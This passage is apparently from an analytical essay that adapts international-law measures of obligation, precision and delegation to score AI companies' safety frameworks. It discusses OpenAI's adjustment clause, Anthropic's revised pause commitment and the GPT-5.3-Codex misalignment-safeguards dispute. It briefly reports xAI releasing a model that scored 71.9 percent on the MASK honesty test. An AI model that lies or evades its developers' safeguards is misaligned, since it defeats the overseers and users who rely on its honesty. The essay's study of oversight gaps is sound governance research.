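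In 2020 a panel found for the first time that a state had failed the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and invoked the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has the same wording. The panel accepted that the break could explain why Saudi Arabia had stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring local lawyers. But it saw no such connection to Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate service that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, because a prosecution would not have required contact with Qataris.

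The US steel disputes depended on whether there was an emergency at all. In December 2022, panels ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about the tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018 on national security grounds. The United States cited a crisis caused by excess steelmaking capacity around the world, but the panels did not accept this as an emergency in international relations, according to IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022). The 2019 post had predicted that American military operations abroad would easily count as an emergency, but that the United States would struggle to connect the tariffs with them. The 2022 post suggests that an argument based on China, the Middle East or the war in Ukraine would probably not have changed the result.

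Washington condemned the ruling, as TRENDS MENA's *US condemns WTO verdict on its steel tariffs* reported, and then appealed to an Appellate Body that had no members left, so the ruling never became binding. A year later, in a case about Turkey's retaliation against the same tariffs, another panel found that the United States had imposed them for security reasons and that they were therefore not safeguards, the temporary protection that WTO rules allow against surges of imports. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules* (2023) described this as conflicting with the 2022 ruling. The conflict may be narrower than that, because the 2023 panel had to decide which set of rules the tariffs fell under, and a government can act for security reasons without meeting every condition of the security exception.

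Some governments have responded by drafting stronger clauses. Under a footnote in a 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" whenever a party invokes it. In March 2026 the United States proposed a similar rule for the whole WTO, under which a panel would only "note the invocation" and not review it (IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026)).

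### Leaving an arms control treaty

Arms control treaties contain a broader kind of self-judging clause, which lets a party end its whole obligation instead of excusing one measure. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty, a party may withdraw when it "decides" that extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. Most later arms control agreements repeat this clause. Abbott and colleagues noted that its self-judging wording further softens the obligation, but that the drafters added the clause to put some limits on what might otherwise have looked like an unconditional right to leave.

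The word "decides" covers the judgement that the events have jeopardized the country's interests. It arguably does not cover whether the events were extraordinary or related to nuclear testing. But the treaty names no court, so other governments can only protest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same formula and also requires a departing state to tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which events it means. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, Britain, Russia and the United States questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, but announced it again in 2003. The duty to state reasons gave the other governments something specific to dispute, and the notice period gave them three months to dispute it.

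In December 2001 the United States used a clause of this kind to give the required six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It cited the spread of long-range missiles to hostile states and terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction. Russia's president called the decision a mistake, but no one had the authority to review it.

### Conditions that refer to a rival

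Safety frameworks contain conditions that depend on what other companies do, such as OpenAI's 2025 adjustment clause. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. Three further conditions then apply.

| Condition | Who decides that it is met | What an outsider could check |
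|---|---|---|
| A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The release, and whatever the rival publishes about its safeguards |
| The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI, by its own assessment | Little, unless OpenAI publishes the assessment |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | No judgement needed | Whether it made an announcement |
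| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | OpenAI, which must share information to support the claim | Whether that information is convincing |

Only the condition on overall risk is worded so that OpenAI judges its own compliance, because it depends on OpenAI's own assessment. The other conditions are facts that a court could examine if any court had authority over the document. OpenAI interprets them because nobody else can.

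The clause requires more than the withdrawal clause in the test ban treaty, because OpenAI must share evidence as well as announce the change. But it sets no notice period. Also, the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI could lower its own while remaining more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised a pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that core commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic therefore decides who its competitors are, how far ahead it is and whether its lead is significant.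 Even a scrupulous company would have to guess at some of this, because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

Under the old version, too, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

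Their argument has some merit, since a strict promise can corrupt the tests that trigger it. But the new condition does not remove the conflict of interest. A company that wants to keep building can now decide that its lead is too small, which outsiders will find harder to check than a published test result.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, complained that the release broke OpenAI's framework. The dispute concerned misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions.

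According to the Midas Project, the "High" rating in cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require them only for a model that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

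OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, since a model that is good at hacking is more worrying if it can also work alone for days. It fits less well with a framework that is supposed to use tests to trigger safeguards. If the company cannot reliably measure one of the two abilities, it decides by impression whether the safeguards apply. OpenAI would have a better case if it had published this reading before it had a model to release.

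Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports no official finding for either reading. She points out that no independent body can resolve such a question before a model is released, though under SB 53 California's Attorney General can sue afterwards. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI arose from the later attack on Hugging Face, so the court may never need to decide what the wording required in February.

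The disputed trigger had no phrase such as "if OpenAI considers", so by the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a court would hold that whether it was met has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the company's opinion. OpenAI could act on its own reading because nobody had the authority to correct it in time, which makes this auto-interpretation rather than a self-judging clause.

An author can judge its own compliance even when a commitment is worded exactly. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated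 the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first replied that its existing evaluations still applied, and later said that it had conducted additional ones. xAI narrowed an exact rule and Google interpreted a vaguer one, both without needing anyone else's agreement.

### A rule for scoring these clauses

A scorer could count the same weakness three times by marking a self-judging clause down under obligation because the author can escape it, under precision because its condition is vague, and under delegation because nobody else checks compliance. The rule below avoids this by assigning each weakness to one dimension.

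| Question for the scorer | If yes, score it under |
|---|---|
| Would the wording leave a condition to the author even if a court could hear the dispute? | Obligation. The wording score is at most 1 if the author judges every condition, and at most 2 if some conditions are matters of fact |
| Do two readers who know nothing about the dispute disagree about what the words require? | Precision |
| Is there nobody outside who can overrule the author's reading? | Delegation |

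A promise whose only condition is the author's opinion should score 1 for wording, because "we will pause if we decide that we should" leaves a company as free as "we may pause". This amends the earlier rule that a condition never changes the wording score. Four versions of a hypothetical promise show how each weakness changes one score.

| Promise | Outside arbitrator | Wording | Precision | Delegation |
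|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pause if the model scores above 50 on the test." | Yes | 3 | High | High |
| "We will pause if we decide that the model has scored above 50 on the test." | Yes | 1 | High | High |
| "We will pause if the model does badly on the test." | Yes | 3 | Low | High |
| "We will pause if the model scores above 50 on the test." | No | 3 | High | Low |

The arbitrator in the second row can still check for good faith, as the International Court did with France. Delegation therefore stays high, although the arbitrator has less to review.

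To tell whether two weaknesses in a clause are separate, the scorer can imagine repairing one and see whether the other remains. If OpenAI appointed an arbitrator, readers could still disagree about when its misalignment safeguards apply, and if it rewrote the trigger clearly, it could still act on a reading that nobody could overrule. That provision can therefore score low on both precision and delegation. An author's claim that its wording is ambiguous is not evidence of ambiguity, so the scorer should give the passage to readers who do not know which interpretation the company prefers, and lower the precision score only if they disagree.

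An exit clause that covers the whole document should affect the score for legal status, not the wording scores of individual promises. For example, the withdrawal clause puts the test ban treaty at level 4 for legal status but should not lower the wording score of the ban on testing. An exception to a particular promise does count against that promise's wording score. OpenAI's rule against deploying "High" models without sufficient safeguards scores 3 for wording on its own but 2 when read with the adjustment clause, because OpenAI judges one of the conditions for relaxing the safeguards and the others are matters of fact. Anthropic's promise to pause scores 1 if the company's view of its own lead is the only condition.

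Duties to announce a decision or give reasons should have their own entries, as Article 17 did in the Djibouti case. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly therefore keeps its score of 3 for wording, and anyone can check whether the company has done so.

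## Scoring precision

A clause is imprecise when neutral readers disagree about what it requires, but a scorer still has to decide how imprecise it is. Abbott and colleagues listed five indicator levels of precision but did not number them or match examples to them, so the table below adds numbers and examples.

| Level | Indicator | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Determinate rules with only narrow issues of interpretation | A speed limit of 50 miles per hour |
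| 4 | Substantial but limited issues of interpretation | The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military measures, which names some examples |
| 3 | Broad areas of discretion | Commercial treaties that require "favorable conditions" for investment |
| 2 | Standards, which have meaning only in a specific situation | The Treaty of Rome's ban on agreements that distort competition |
| 1 | Impossible to determine whether conduct complies | A duty to "provide for high labor standards", in a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |

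Precision covers both the objective and the means of reaching it, but a clause may be precise about only one. The Kyoto Protocol fixed how much each industrialized country could emit but left most of the choice of methods to governments. A scorer should record whether the score describes the objective or the means.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule and a ban on reckless driving a standard. A legislature usually writes rules in advance, while courts apply standards afterwards. Under a standard, a court can consider a person's circumstances, but people know less beforehand about what they may do. The Treaty of Rome contains a rule against price-fixing, which its drafters could foresee, and a standard for conduct they could not foresee.

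Precedent makes the order of the lower levels doubtful. After decades of rulings, a level 2 standard can give a company more guidance than a level 3 clause that no court has interpreted. A scorer therefore has to say whether a score describes the text alone or the text together with its case law.

A precise rule can also constrain people less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give an example they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal, a "drive slowly" sign brings them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. In the terms used for the paper mill, the limit is precise but shallow. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes.

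The example works because the drivers interpret "slowly" honestly. But Abbott and colleagues expected general wording to weaken most rules that no outsider has precise authority to interpret.

Vague wording can also be evidence about obligation. The US State Department's manual says that very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be legally bound. If a text's legal status is clear from other evidence, the scorer should count its vagueness only under precision.

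### Expert judgement

In the Continent of International Law project (COIL), which Koremenos built on a random sample of agreements, trained readers rated each agreement on a four-point scale from very vague to very precise, based on how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying.

*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) gives examples of different levels of precision. The rule in the 1962 International Coffee Agreement that exporters may not exceed their quotas is very precise because an appendix lists the quotas. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military measures is somewhat precise because it mentions bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but the list is not exhaustive. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives everyone a right to "civil and political rights", which is very vague because the article defines neither term.

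Two coders read each agreement separately, and most had trained for nine to twelve months. They disagreed on about 4 percent of answers across 375 questions with fixed answers. That rate understates disagreement about precision, since many of the other questions were factual, such as whether an agreement provides for penalties. A third coder reread the whole sample for precision alone and changed the rating of 15 percent of the agreements, about 35 out of 234. All but one of these ratings moved by a single step. The 15 percent is a better measure of how much careful readers can differ when they judge precision. COIL's *Data Files* include the glossary and the coding instrument, so another team could repeat the coding.

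| Field | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0% | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Environment | 2% | 28% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights | 7% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| Security | 2% | 17% | 45% | 36% |

Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, argues that vague language in human rights treaties was a rational choice by states that wanted to cooperate, although critics could take these figures as proof that governments never meant to keep the treaties. Coffee exporters need exact quotas because one country's oversupply can bring down the price for everyone. A ban on child labour still achieves something if one country protects everyone under 18 and another only those under 15. Governments that disagree about the norm but do not need to match each other exactly can settle on loose wording. For example, the American Convention on Human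 Rights requires the law to protect life "in general, from the moment of conception". Drafters added "in general" because 12 of the 23 member states permitted abortion in some cases.

Koremenos and Hong tested this explanation with a statistical model. Once they controlled for the number of parties and the kind of problem the states faced, the negative association between human rights and precision fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The result depends partly on how researchers identified each problem, which they inferred from the agreement's aims and historical background. A coder who sees exact quotas may conclude that the parties needed exact coordination. COIL's use of separate coding teams reduced this risk but could not remove it.

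COIL's instructions also treat clear statements of what parties "shall" or "shall not" do as a sign of precision. A scorer who has already scored modal verbs under obligation should ignore them when scoring precision, or a firm verb will raise both scores.

### Numbers and checklists

Training readers for most of a year is expensive, so other researchers look for features that anyone can spot. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) studied environmental agreements and checked whether each contained specific targets or quotas. The test is quick and repeatable, and it separates the Montreal Protocol from the vaguer ozone convention that came before it.

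A rule can be precise without a number. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy archives unconditionally, but a scorer who looked only for numerical targets would miss that precision. A rule with a number can also leave open which cases it covers, as when xAI exempted its coding model from its limit on lying.

Mark Manger and Clint Peinhardt (2017) measured the precision of investment treaties by looking for clauses specific to that field. With a checklist of this kind, coders might check whether a treaty defines "investment", explains what "fair and equitable treatment" requires and states when a regulation amounts to expropriation. This method captures non-numerical detail, and two coders should rarely disagree about whether a definition is there. But the checklist doesn't work for other kinds of agreement, and it misses any vagueness its designer did not anticipate.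 For safety frameworks, coders might check whether the text names the test, the score that triggers safeguards and the deadline for acting.

### Counting vague words

Gastinger and Schmidtke (2022), in *Measuring Precision Precisely*, wanted a method that would work on any agreement and give the same result whoever used it. Scholars had described the European Union both as highly precise and as an organization of "studied imprecision". Their dictionary-based measure of imprecision (DIMI) counts sentences that contain vague words.

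They began with the 2000 article and a companion article by Abbott and Snidal, and reviewed 473 articles that cited at least one of the two and had at least five citations themselves. The core of their dictionary was seven words that scholars had treated as signs of vagueness: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". They added synonyms from a thesaurus, which brought the total to 54.

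A program then splits a text into sentences, treating colons and semicolons as sentence endings, and drops anything of four words or fewer. The score is the number of sentences with at least one listed word, divided by the total number of sentences. If 20 out of 200 sentences contain such a word, the score is 0.1. A sentence with three vague words counts once, because linguists have argued that a single vague word makes the whole sentence vague.

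Gastinger and Schmidtke applied this method to the founding treaties of 76 international organizations, almost 20,000 sentences, leaving out preambles, annexes and protocols. On average, 9.3 percent of an organization's sentences were imprecise. "Necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable" appeared in more than 1,500 sentences, while the next seven words on the list together appeared in only about 500.

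Leaving out the synonyms, or any one of the seven core words, made little difference to the main findings. Scores based on the share of vague words instead of vague sentences correlated with the original scores at 0.93. These checks show that DIMI is consistent, but they cannot show whether it measures precision, because every version counts the same kind of word. None of the three COIL examples above contains a core word, so if only those words are counted, the African Charter's sentence and the coffee quotas score as equally precise.

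### The Helsinki Final Act and ASEAN

The Helsinki Final Act, the founding document of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), was the least precise text in the ranking, with 23.4 percent of its sentences marked as imprecise. The 2000 table, however, codes it as high on precision.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. DIMI ranks Helsinki last among 76 organizations, but more than three quarters of its sentences still contain no listed word, and a scorer who divides all texts into high and low might reasonably put it in the upper half. The Final Act's precision also varies widely. It asks states to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, which is as exact as most treaties get. Its promises on subjects such as family visits and cultural exchange are much looser. Gastinger and Schmidtke attribute its vague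 words to the two and a half years diplomats spent fighting over the text. A single score for the whole document, from either method, hides the difference between its exact and loose parts.

The founding text of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Bangkok Declaration of 1967, scored zero, which makes it perfectly precise by this measure. But the declaration aims to accelerate economic growth, promote regional peace and encourage collaboration on "matters of common interest" (ASEAN, 2022). A COIL coder who asked how to tell whether a member was complying with these aims would probably rate them very vague.

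Gastinger and Schmidtke deliberately left "common interest", "good faith" and "opinion" out of the dictionary. They wanted only words that states habitually use to widen the room for interpretation, since a broader test would include most adjectives and many nouns. They also argue that the result makes sense, because the founders settled the text in a few uncontroversial meetings and gave nobody a basis for expansive interpretation.

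The declaration contains no hedging words because the founders stated aims so general that they had nothing to hedge, but that doesn't make it precise. DIMI measures how often drafters qualify their promises with certain adjectives, so it misses promises that are vague because their nouns are general. It may miss them most often in short declarations of principle.

### Ten sentences from OpenAI's framework

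The table applies the method to a company policy, using ten sentences from OpenAI's April 2025 framework. It paraphrases each sentence and lists any of the seven core words that appear in the original. The last column gives one person's rating of each sentence on the five levels, based on COIL's question about how easy it would be to tell whether the company was complying. A second reader might move several of the ratings by a level.

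| Sentence, paraphrased | Core word | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | None | 3 |
| 2. A model is "High" in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None | 3 |
| 3. "High" models must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | None | 2 |
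| 4. Leadership can approve or reject recommendations, and a board committee oversees its decisions | None | 4 |
| 5. The advisory group will strive to recommend actions that disrupt as little as possible | None | 2 |
| 6. The committee sees processes, can review decisions and can require reports as necessary | Necessary | 3 |
| 7. The board may reverse a decision where necessary | Necessary | 4 |
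| 8. Further development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard | Critical | 4 |
| 9. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system, it could adjust its safeguards, but only on certain conditions | None | 3 |
| 10. The conditions: no meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that stay more protective than the rival's | None | 3 |

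Three of the ten sentences contain a core word, so the score is 0.3, or 30 percent. The human reader places seven sentences at level 3 or below, which gives 70 percent. The two methods agree only on sentences 4 and 6. Neither figure estimates the score for the whole framework, because the ten sentences are not a random sample. The disagreements do show several kinds of error.

Sentence 8 counts as imprecise only because it contains "Critical", which is part of a threshold's name. Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", so every mention would raise its score, while a company that numbered its thresholds would avoid this increase. A scorer should remove defined terms before counting, which lowers the result here to 20 percent.

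In sentence 7, "necessary" lets the board decide when to act, but the power itself is clear. The rule for self-judging clauses already records that kind of discretion under obligation.

The more serious errors are the omissions. Most of the uncertainty in these sentences comes from "meaningful", "sufficiently" and "rigorously", none of which is a core word. The full dictionary does include "sufficient", so the program might catch sentence 3 if it also recognizes the adverb. But no list of adjectives would catch sentence 2, because the difficulty there is measuring how much a model speeds up research.

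The tenth sentence also shows a drawback of scoring by sentence. Its duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly would reach level 5 as a separate provision, but it shares a score with two much looser conditions.

For scoring a single framework, having two people read each provision and recording how often they disagree is better than using the dictionary. The dictionary is more useful for comparing successive versions of one framework. If a new version uses "appropriate" twice as often, the scorer knows which passages to reread.

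### Who gains from imprecision

A vague text gives discretion to any court that can interpret it. The Rome Statute requires a case to be grave enough to justify action by the International Criminal Court, but lets the Court's prosecutor and judges decide how grave that is. Governments sometimes regret the result. After arbitrators broadly interpreted NAFTA's promise of "fair and equitable treatment" for investors, the three member governments issued a binding interpretation in July 2001 that narrowed it.

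COIL and DIMI use different methods and samples, but both link vague wording to outside authority. Koremenos and Hong report that less precise agreements are more likely to give an international body power to settle disputes. Gastinger and Schmidtke found that the share of imprecise sentences was about 20 percentage points higher in organizations that delegate the most than in those that delegate the least, although the link was weaker when they counted words instead of sentences. Neither finding shows whether states tolerate vague wording because a court exists or create a court because they could not agree on exact wording.

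Without a body to interpret the text, the parties interpret it themselves, and the strongest has the most freedom to act on its own reading. The share of imprecise sentences was about 15 percentage points higher in founding treaties with exactly one major power among the founders than in other founding treaties. Gastinger and Schmidtke suggest that vague rules compensate a powerful state for taking part, because it can follow its own interests without openly breaking the rules. They claim only a correlation.

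Two texts on AI safety show the same contrast. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and Amazon's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards. Both adjectives are among the seven core words, so DIMI would treat the two commitments alike. But the European Commission decides what "adequate" means when it enforces the Act, and courts can review its decision, while Amazon decides what is "appropriate" under a purely voluntary policy. California's SB 53 could eventually bring a phrase like Amazon's before a judge, but the state would have to prove that the company broke a promise that rules out very little.

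James Morrow's study of how armies treated prisoners of war, cited by Koremenos and Hong, suggests that exact wording matters more when a text is not binding. When at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty, the clarity of its rules significantly affected whether the two sides' conduct matched. When both had ratified it, clarity had no discernible effect. The finding may not carry over to company policies, because armies can retaliate against each other's prisoners, while the people at risk from an AI model have no comparable response.

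### When vague rules suit frontier AI

Vague wording can be the better choice when nobody yet knows what conduct to require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how governments should regulate the most capable AI systems. One of its examples of a principle is that such systems should be "safe and secure", whereas a rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities according to a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and make it clearer to developers what they must do, but they are harder to adapt, and they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

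Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think requirements should then probably become more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are good enough, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They want close oversight because they assume developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They add that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

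Schuett and colleagues' argument supports vague requirements that a regulator supervises. The European arrangement comes closest to this, because officials can read the signatories' frameworks and fine providers. A voluntary framework is vague and has no supervisor, and it is written by the party whose incentives Schuett and colleagues distrust.

A company can still be exact about procedure when the science is not developed enough to support an exact threshold. It can state which tests it will run and by what date, who outside the company will see the results, and what it will do if the results are unclear. Those provisions can score level 5 even if the threshold scores level 2 or 3.

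## Scoring delegation

A company delegates a little when it shows its test results to an outsider, if its policy gives the outsider a job to do, and a great deal when it accepts a court's ruling. Abbott and colleagues ranked the levels in between on two lists, one for settling disputes and one for making and implementing rules. They did not number the levels, so the numbers in the tables below are additions, as are some of the examples.

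| Level | Dispute resolution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Courts with binding decisions, general jurisdiction, direct private access, power to supplement rules, and a role for domestic courts | European Court of Justice |
| 6 | Courts whose jurisdiction, access or authority is limited or depends on consent | International Court of Justice |
| 5 | Binding arbitration | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal |
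| 4 | Nonbinding arbitration | Panels under the old GATT |
| 3 | Conciliation and mediation | Conciliation under the Law of the Sea Convention |
| 2 | Institutionalized bargaining | Regular talks in a standing committee |
| 1 | Pure political bargaining | Negotiation with no agreed procedure |

| Level | Rule making and implementation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Binding regulations with centralized enforcement | A national agency that writes emission rules and fines polluters |
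| 7 | Binding regulations with consent or opt-out | European Commission regulations that need member states' assent |
| 6 | Binding internal policies; approval of enforcement by others | World Bank lending policies; WTO approval of trade retaliation |
| 5 | Coordination standards | Technical rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization |
| 4 | Draft conventions; monitoring and publicity | International Labour Organization |
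| 3 | Recommendations; confidential monitoring | An inspector who reports only to the government inspected |
| 2 | Normative statements | A declaration of principles |
| 1 | Forum for negotiations | A regular conference with no powers of its own |

The top row of the first list combines five features, and a court can have only some of them. The European Court of Human Rights takes complaints from individuals and binds states, but it hears only cases under one convention and its protocols. A scorer has to decide how much that limit matters. On the second list, an inspector who may publish scores one level higher than one who reports in confidence, and that difference matters a great deal for AI companies.

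In their companion article of 2000, Abbott and Snidal used a coarser notation with three steps. A capital D means strong powers to judge disputes or independent administrative power; a small d means substantial information gathering, monitoring or nonbinding arbitration; and a dash means a low level, such as a consultative body that helps governments bargain. With the same marks for obligation and precision, hard law is {O,P,D}. Two scorers should agree more often on three steps than on seven or eight. But the small d covers both monitors, who report what happened, and arbitrators, who also say what a rule means. And because the dash means low delegation rather than none, a company policy that involves no outsider needs a separate mark.

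### Bradley and Kelley's types of authority

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) uses "international delegation" for cases in which at least two states authorize an international body to decide or act. This grant of authority distinguishes a delegate from anyone else who does similar work. A private group that inspects prisons on its own initiative may do the same job as a treaty committee, but no state has delegated anything to it. Similarly, the Midas Project had no authority from OpenAI when it accused the company of breaking its own framework, so its complaint adds nothing to OpenAI's delegation score, however good the argument was.

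Their definition leaves out grants of authority by a single state and was not meant for companies, but their list of the kinds of authority a body can receive is useful for company policies.

| Type | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Create or amend treaties, or issue binding directives | UN Security Council resolutions on peace and security |
| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute, with or without binding force | International Court of Justice |
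| Regulatory | Fill gaps in existing obligations or interpret them | WTO interpretations adopted by a three-fourths vote |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Check compliance or press for it | Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Agenda-setting | Formally propose measures or keep them off the agenda | The European Commission's sole right to initiate EU legislation |
| Research and advice | Gather information and recommend | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
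| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | World Bank |
| Redelegation | Pass authority to another body | The European Commission's use of a private accounting standards board |

Two further variables determine how extensive a grant of authority is. The first, legal effect, depends on whether the body's decisions are binding and whether anyone can enforce them. The Security Council can back its resolutions with sanctions or force. The International Court of Justice also issues binding judgments but has no direct means of enforcing them, and the Council had never enforced one when Bradley and Kelley wrote.

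A body's independence depends on its mandate, oversight, procedures, finances and permanence. A body has little independence if its mandate is narrow, its members supervise it closely, it needs their consent to act, it relies on voluntary contributions, and members can leave immediately. A body can also be more independent of some members than of others. The World Bank, for example, is less independent of the United States than of a small borrower.

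Bradley and Kelley describe the two ends of each variable but assign no points, so two readers could describe a body in the same terms and still rank it differently. They also note that more precise wording can delegate less authority. The Security Council's authority, for example, is broad partly because "threat to the peace" is vague.

In *The Myth of International Delegation*, Guzman and Landsidle (2008) argued that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and that states carefully limit the few they make. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a long list of powers as a large transfer of control. It is less persuasive if delegation includes monitoring and advice. States often grant these powers, which can put pressure on governments without binding them.

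### The Measure of International Authority

In *International Authority*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) present the Measure of International Authority, which scores delegation separately from pooling in 76 international organizations from 1950 to 2010. States delegate when they give authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. They pool authority when they decide together and give up their individual vetoes. Bradley and Kelley count both as delegation, but Hooghe and Marks separate them because the risks differ. An independent body may pursue its own agenda, while a state that pools authority may be outvoted.

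The coders ask who sits on each of an organization's bodies, who selects them, and what role the body has in setting the agenda and making the final decision. They ask these questions for six areas: admitting members, suspending members, constitutional reform, the budget, members' financial compliance and policy. Delegation rises with a body's independence from governments and with its role in decisions. Pooling rises as governments give up vetoes and as the resulting decisions bind them more firmly. According to *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), another chapter of the book, the scheme has 34 items and produces between 57 and 134 observations per organization each year.

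Seven indicators cover disputes. They leave out negotiation, mediation and conciliation, which fill the bottom three levels of the 2000 list.

| Indicator | Question | Organizations scoring above zero in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the system apply to all members? | 63% |
| Third-party review | Can a case go ahead over the other side's objections? | 62% |
| Tribunal | Is there a standing tribunal? | 62% |
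| Binding force | Do rulings bind the parties? | 57% |
| Access | Can anyone other than a state bring a case? | 26% |
| Remedy | Can a state retaliate, or must domestic courts act on the ruling? | 26% |
| Preliminary ruling | Can domestic courts refer questions to the tribunal? | 16% |

The seven features form a rough ladder, so an organization with one feature usually has those above it in the table. Loevinger's H measures how well cases fit such a ladder. It is 1 when no case breaks the order and about 0 when the order is no better than chance. The chapter reports 0.76 for the whole scale, but its totals, 58 breaks against 181.5 expected by chance, give 0.68. Both figures are above 0.5, the usual threshold for a strong ladder. Most of these organizations can issue binding rulings but few let private parties start a case, which fits part of Guzman and Landsidle's argument.

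The researchers discussed their scores with one another, so they could not measure how often separate coders would agree. They accepted this because they worried more about systematic error than random error, and thought the main difficulty with an abstract concept is making sure that a score measures what it is meant to measure. In 2005, at an earlier stage of the project, two teams scored organizations independently and agreed reasonably well, but the researchers later realized that their scale had mixed up how many subjects an organization handled with how much authority it had. Independent coders can therefore agree on a poor measure, but discussion may not produce a good one either, because a group that talks until it agrees can share a mistake. The book explains its scores for 46 organizations and flags those that rest on thin or contradictory information, borderline cases or disagreement,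 so that outsiders can check them.

The measure records only formal rules. Hooghe and Marks compare this to studying the speed limit instead of how often people speed. A scorer of company policies also has to start with the formal rules, because outsiders can rarely see how a committee behaves in practice.

### A test for company policies

A policy may mention experts, committees, auditors and partners without giving any of them authority over the company. Six questions help a scorer tell whether a real third party is involved.

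| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Is the body outside the company? | Whether its members are employees, directors or owners |
| What may it decide? | Facts, advice, the meaning of the policy, or whether a model is released |
| Can the company overrule it? | Who has the last word, and whether the company must give reasons |
| Who appoints and pays it? | Who can dismiss it, and what other business it has with the company |
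| What does it see? | Unpublished evidence, staff, and models before release |
| May it publish? | Whether the company can delay, edit or block its report |

A body that fails the first question gets no delegation score, although the scorer can record it separately as an internal check. The scorer uses the other answers to give two scores, one for finding out what happened and one for deciding what a promise means, because these are different jobs.

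| Score | Fact-finding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No outside body has this job | The company alone decides what its words require |
| Low | An outsider sees what the company selects, or needs permission to publish | The policy asks for an outsider's informal opinion |
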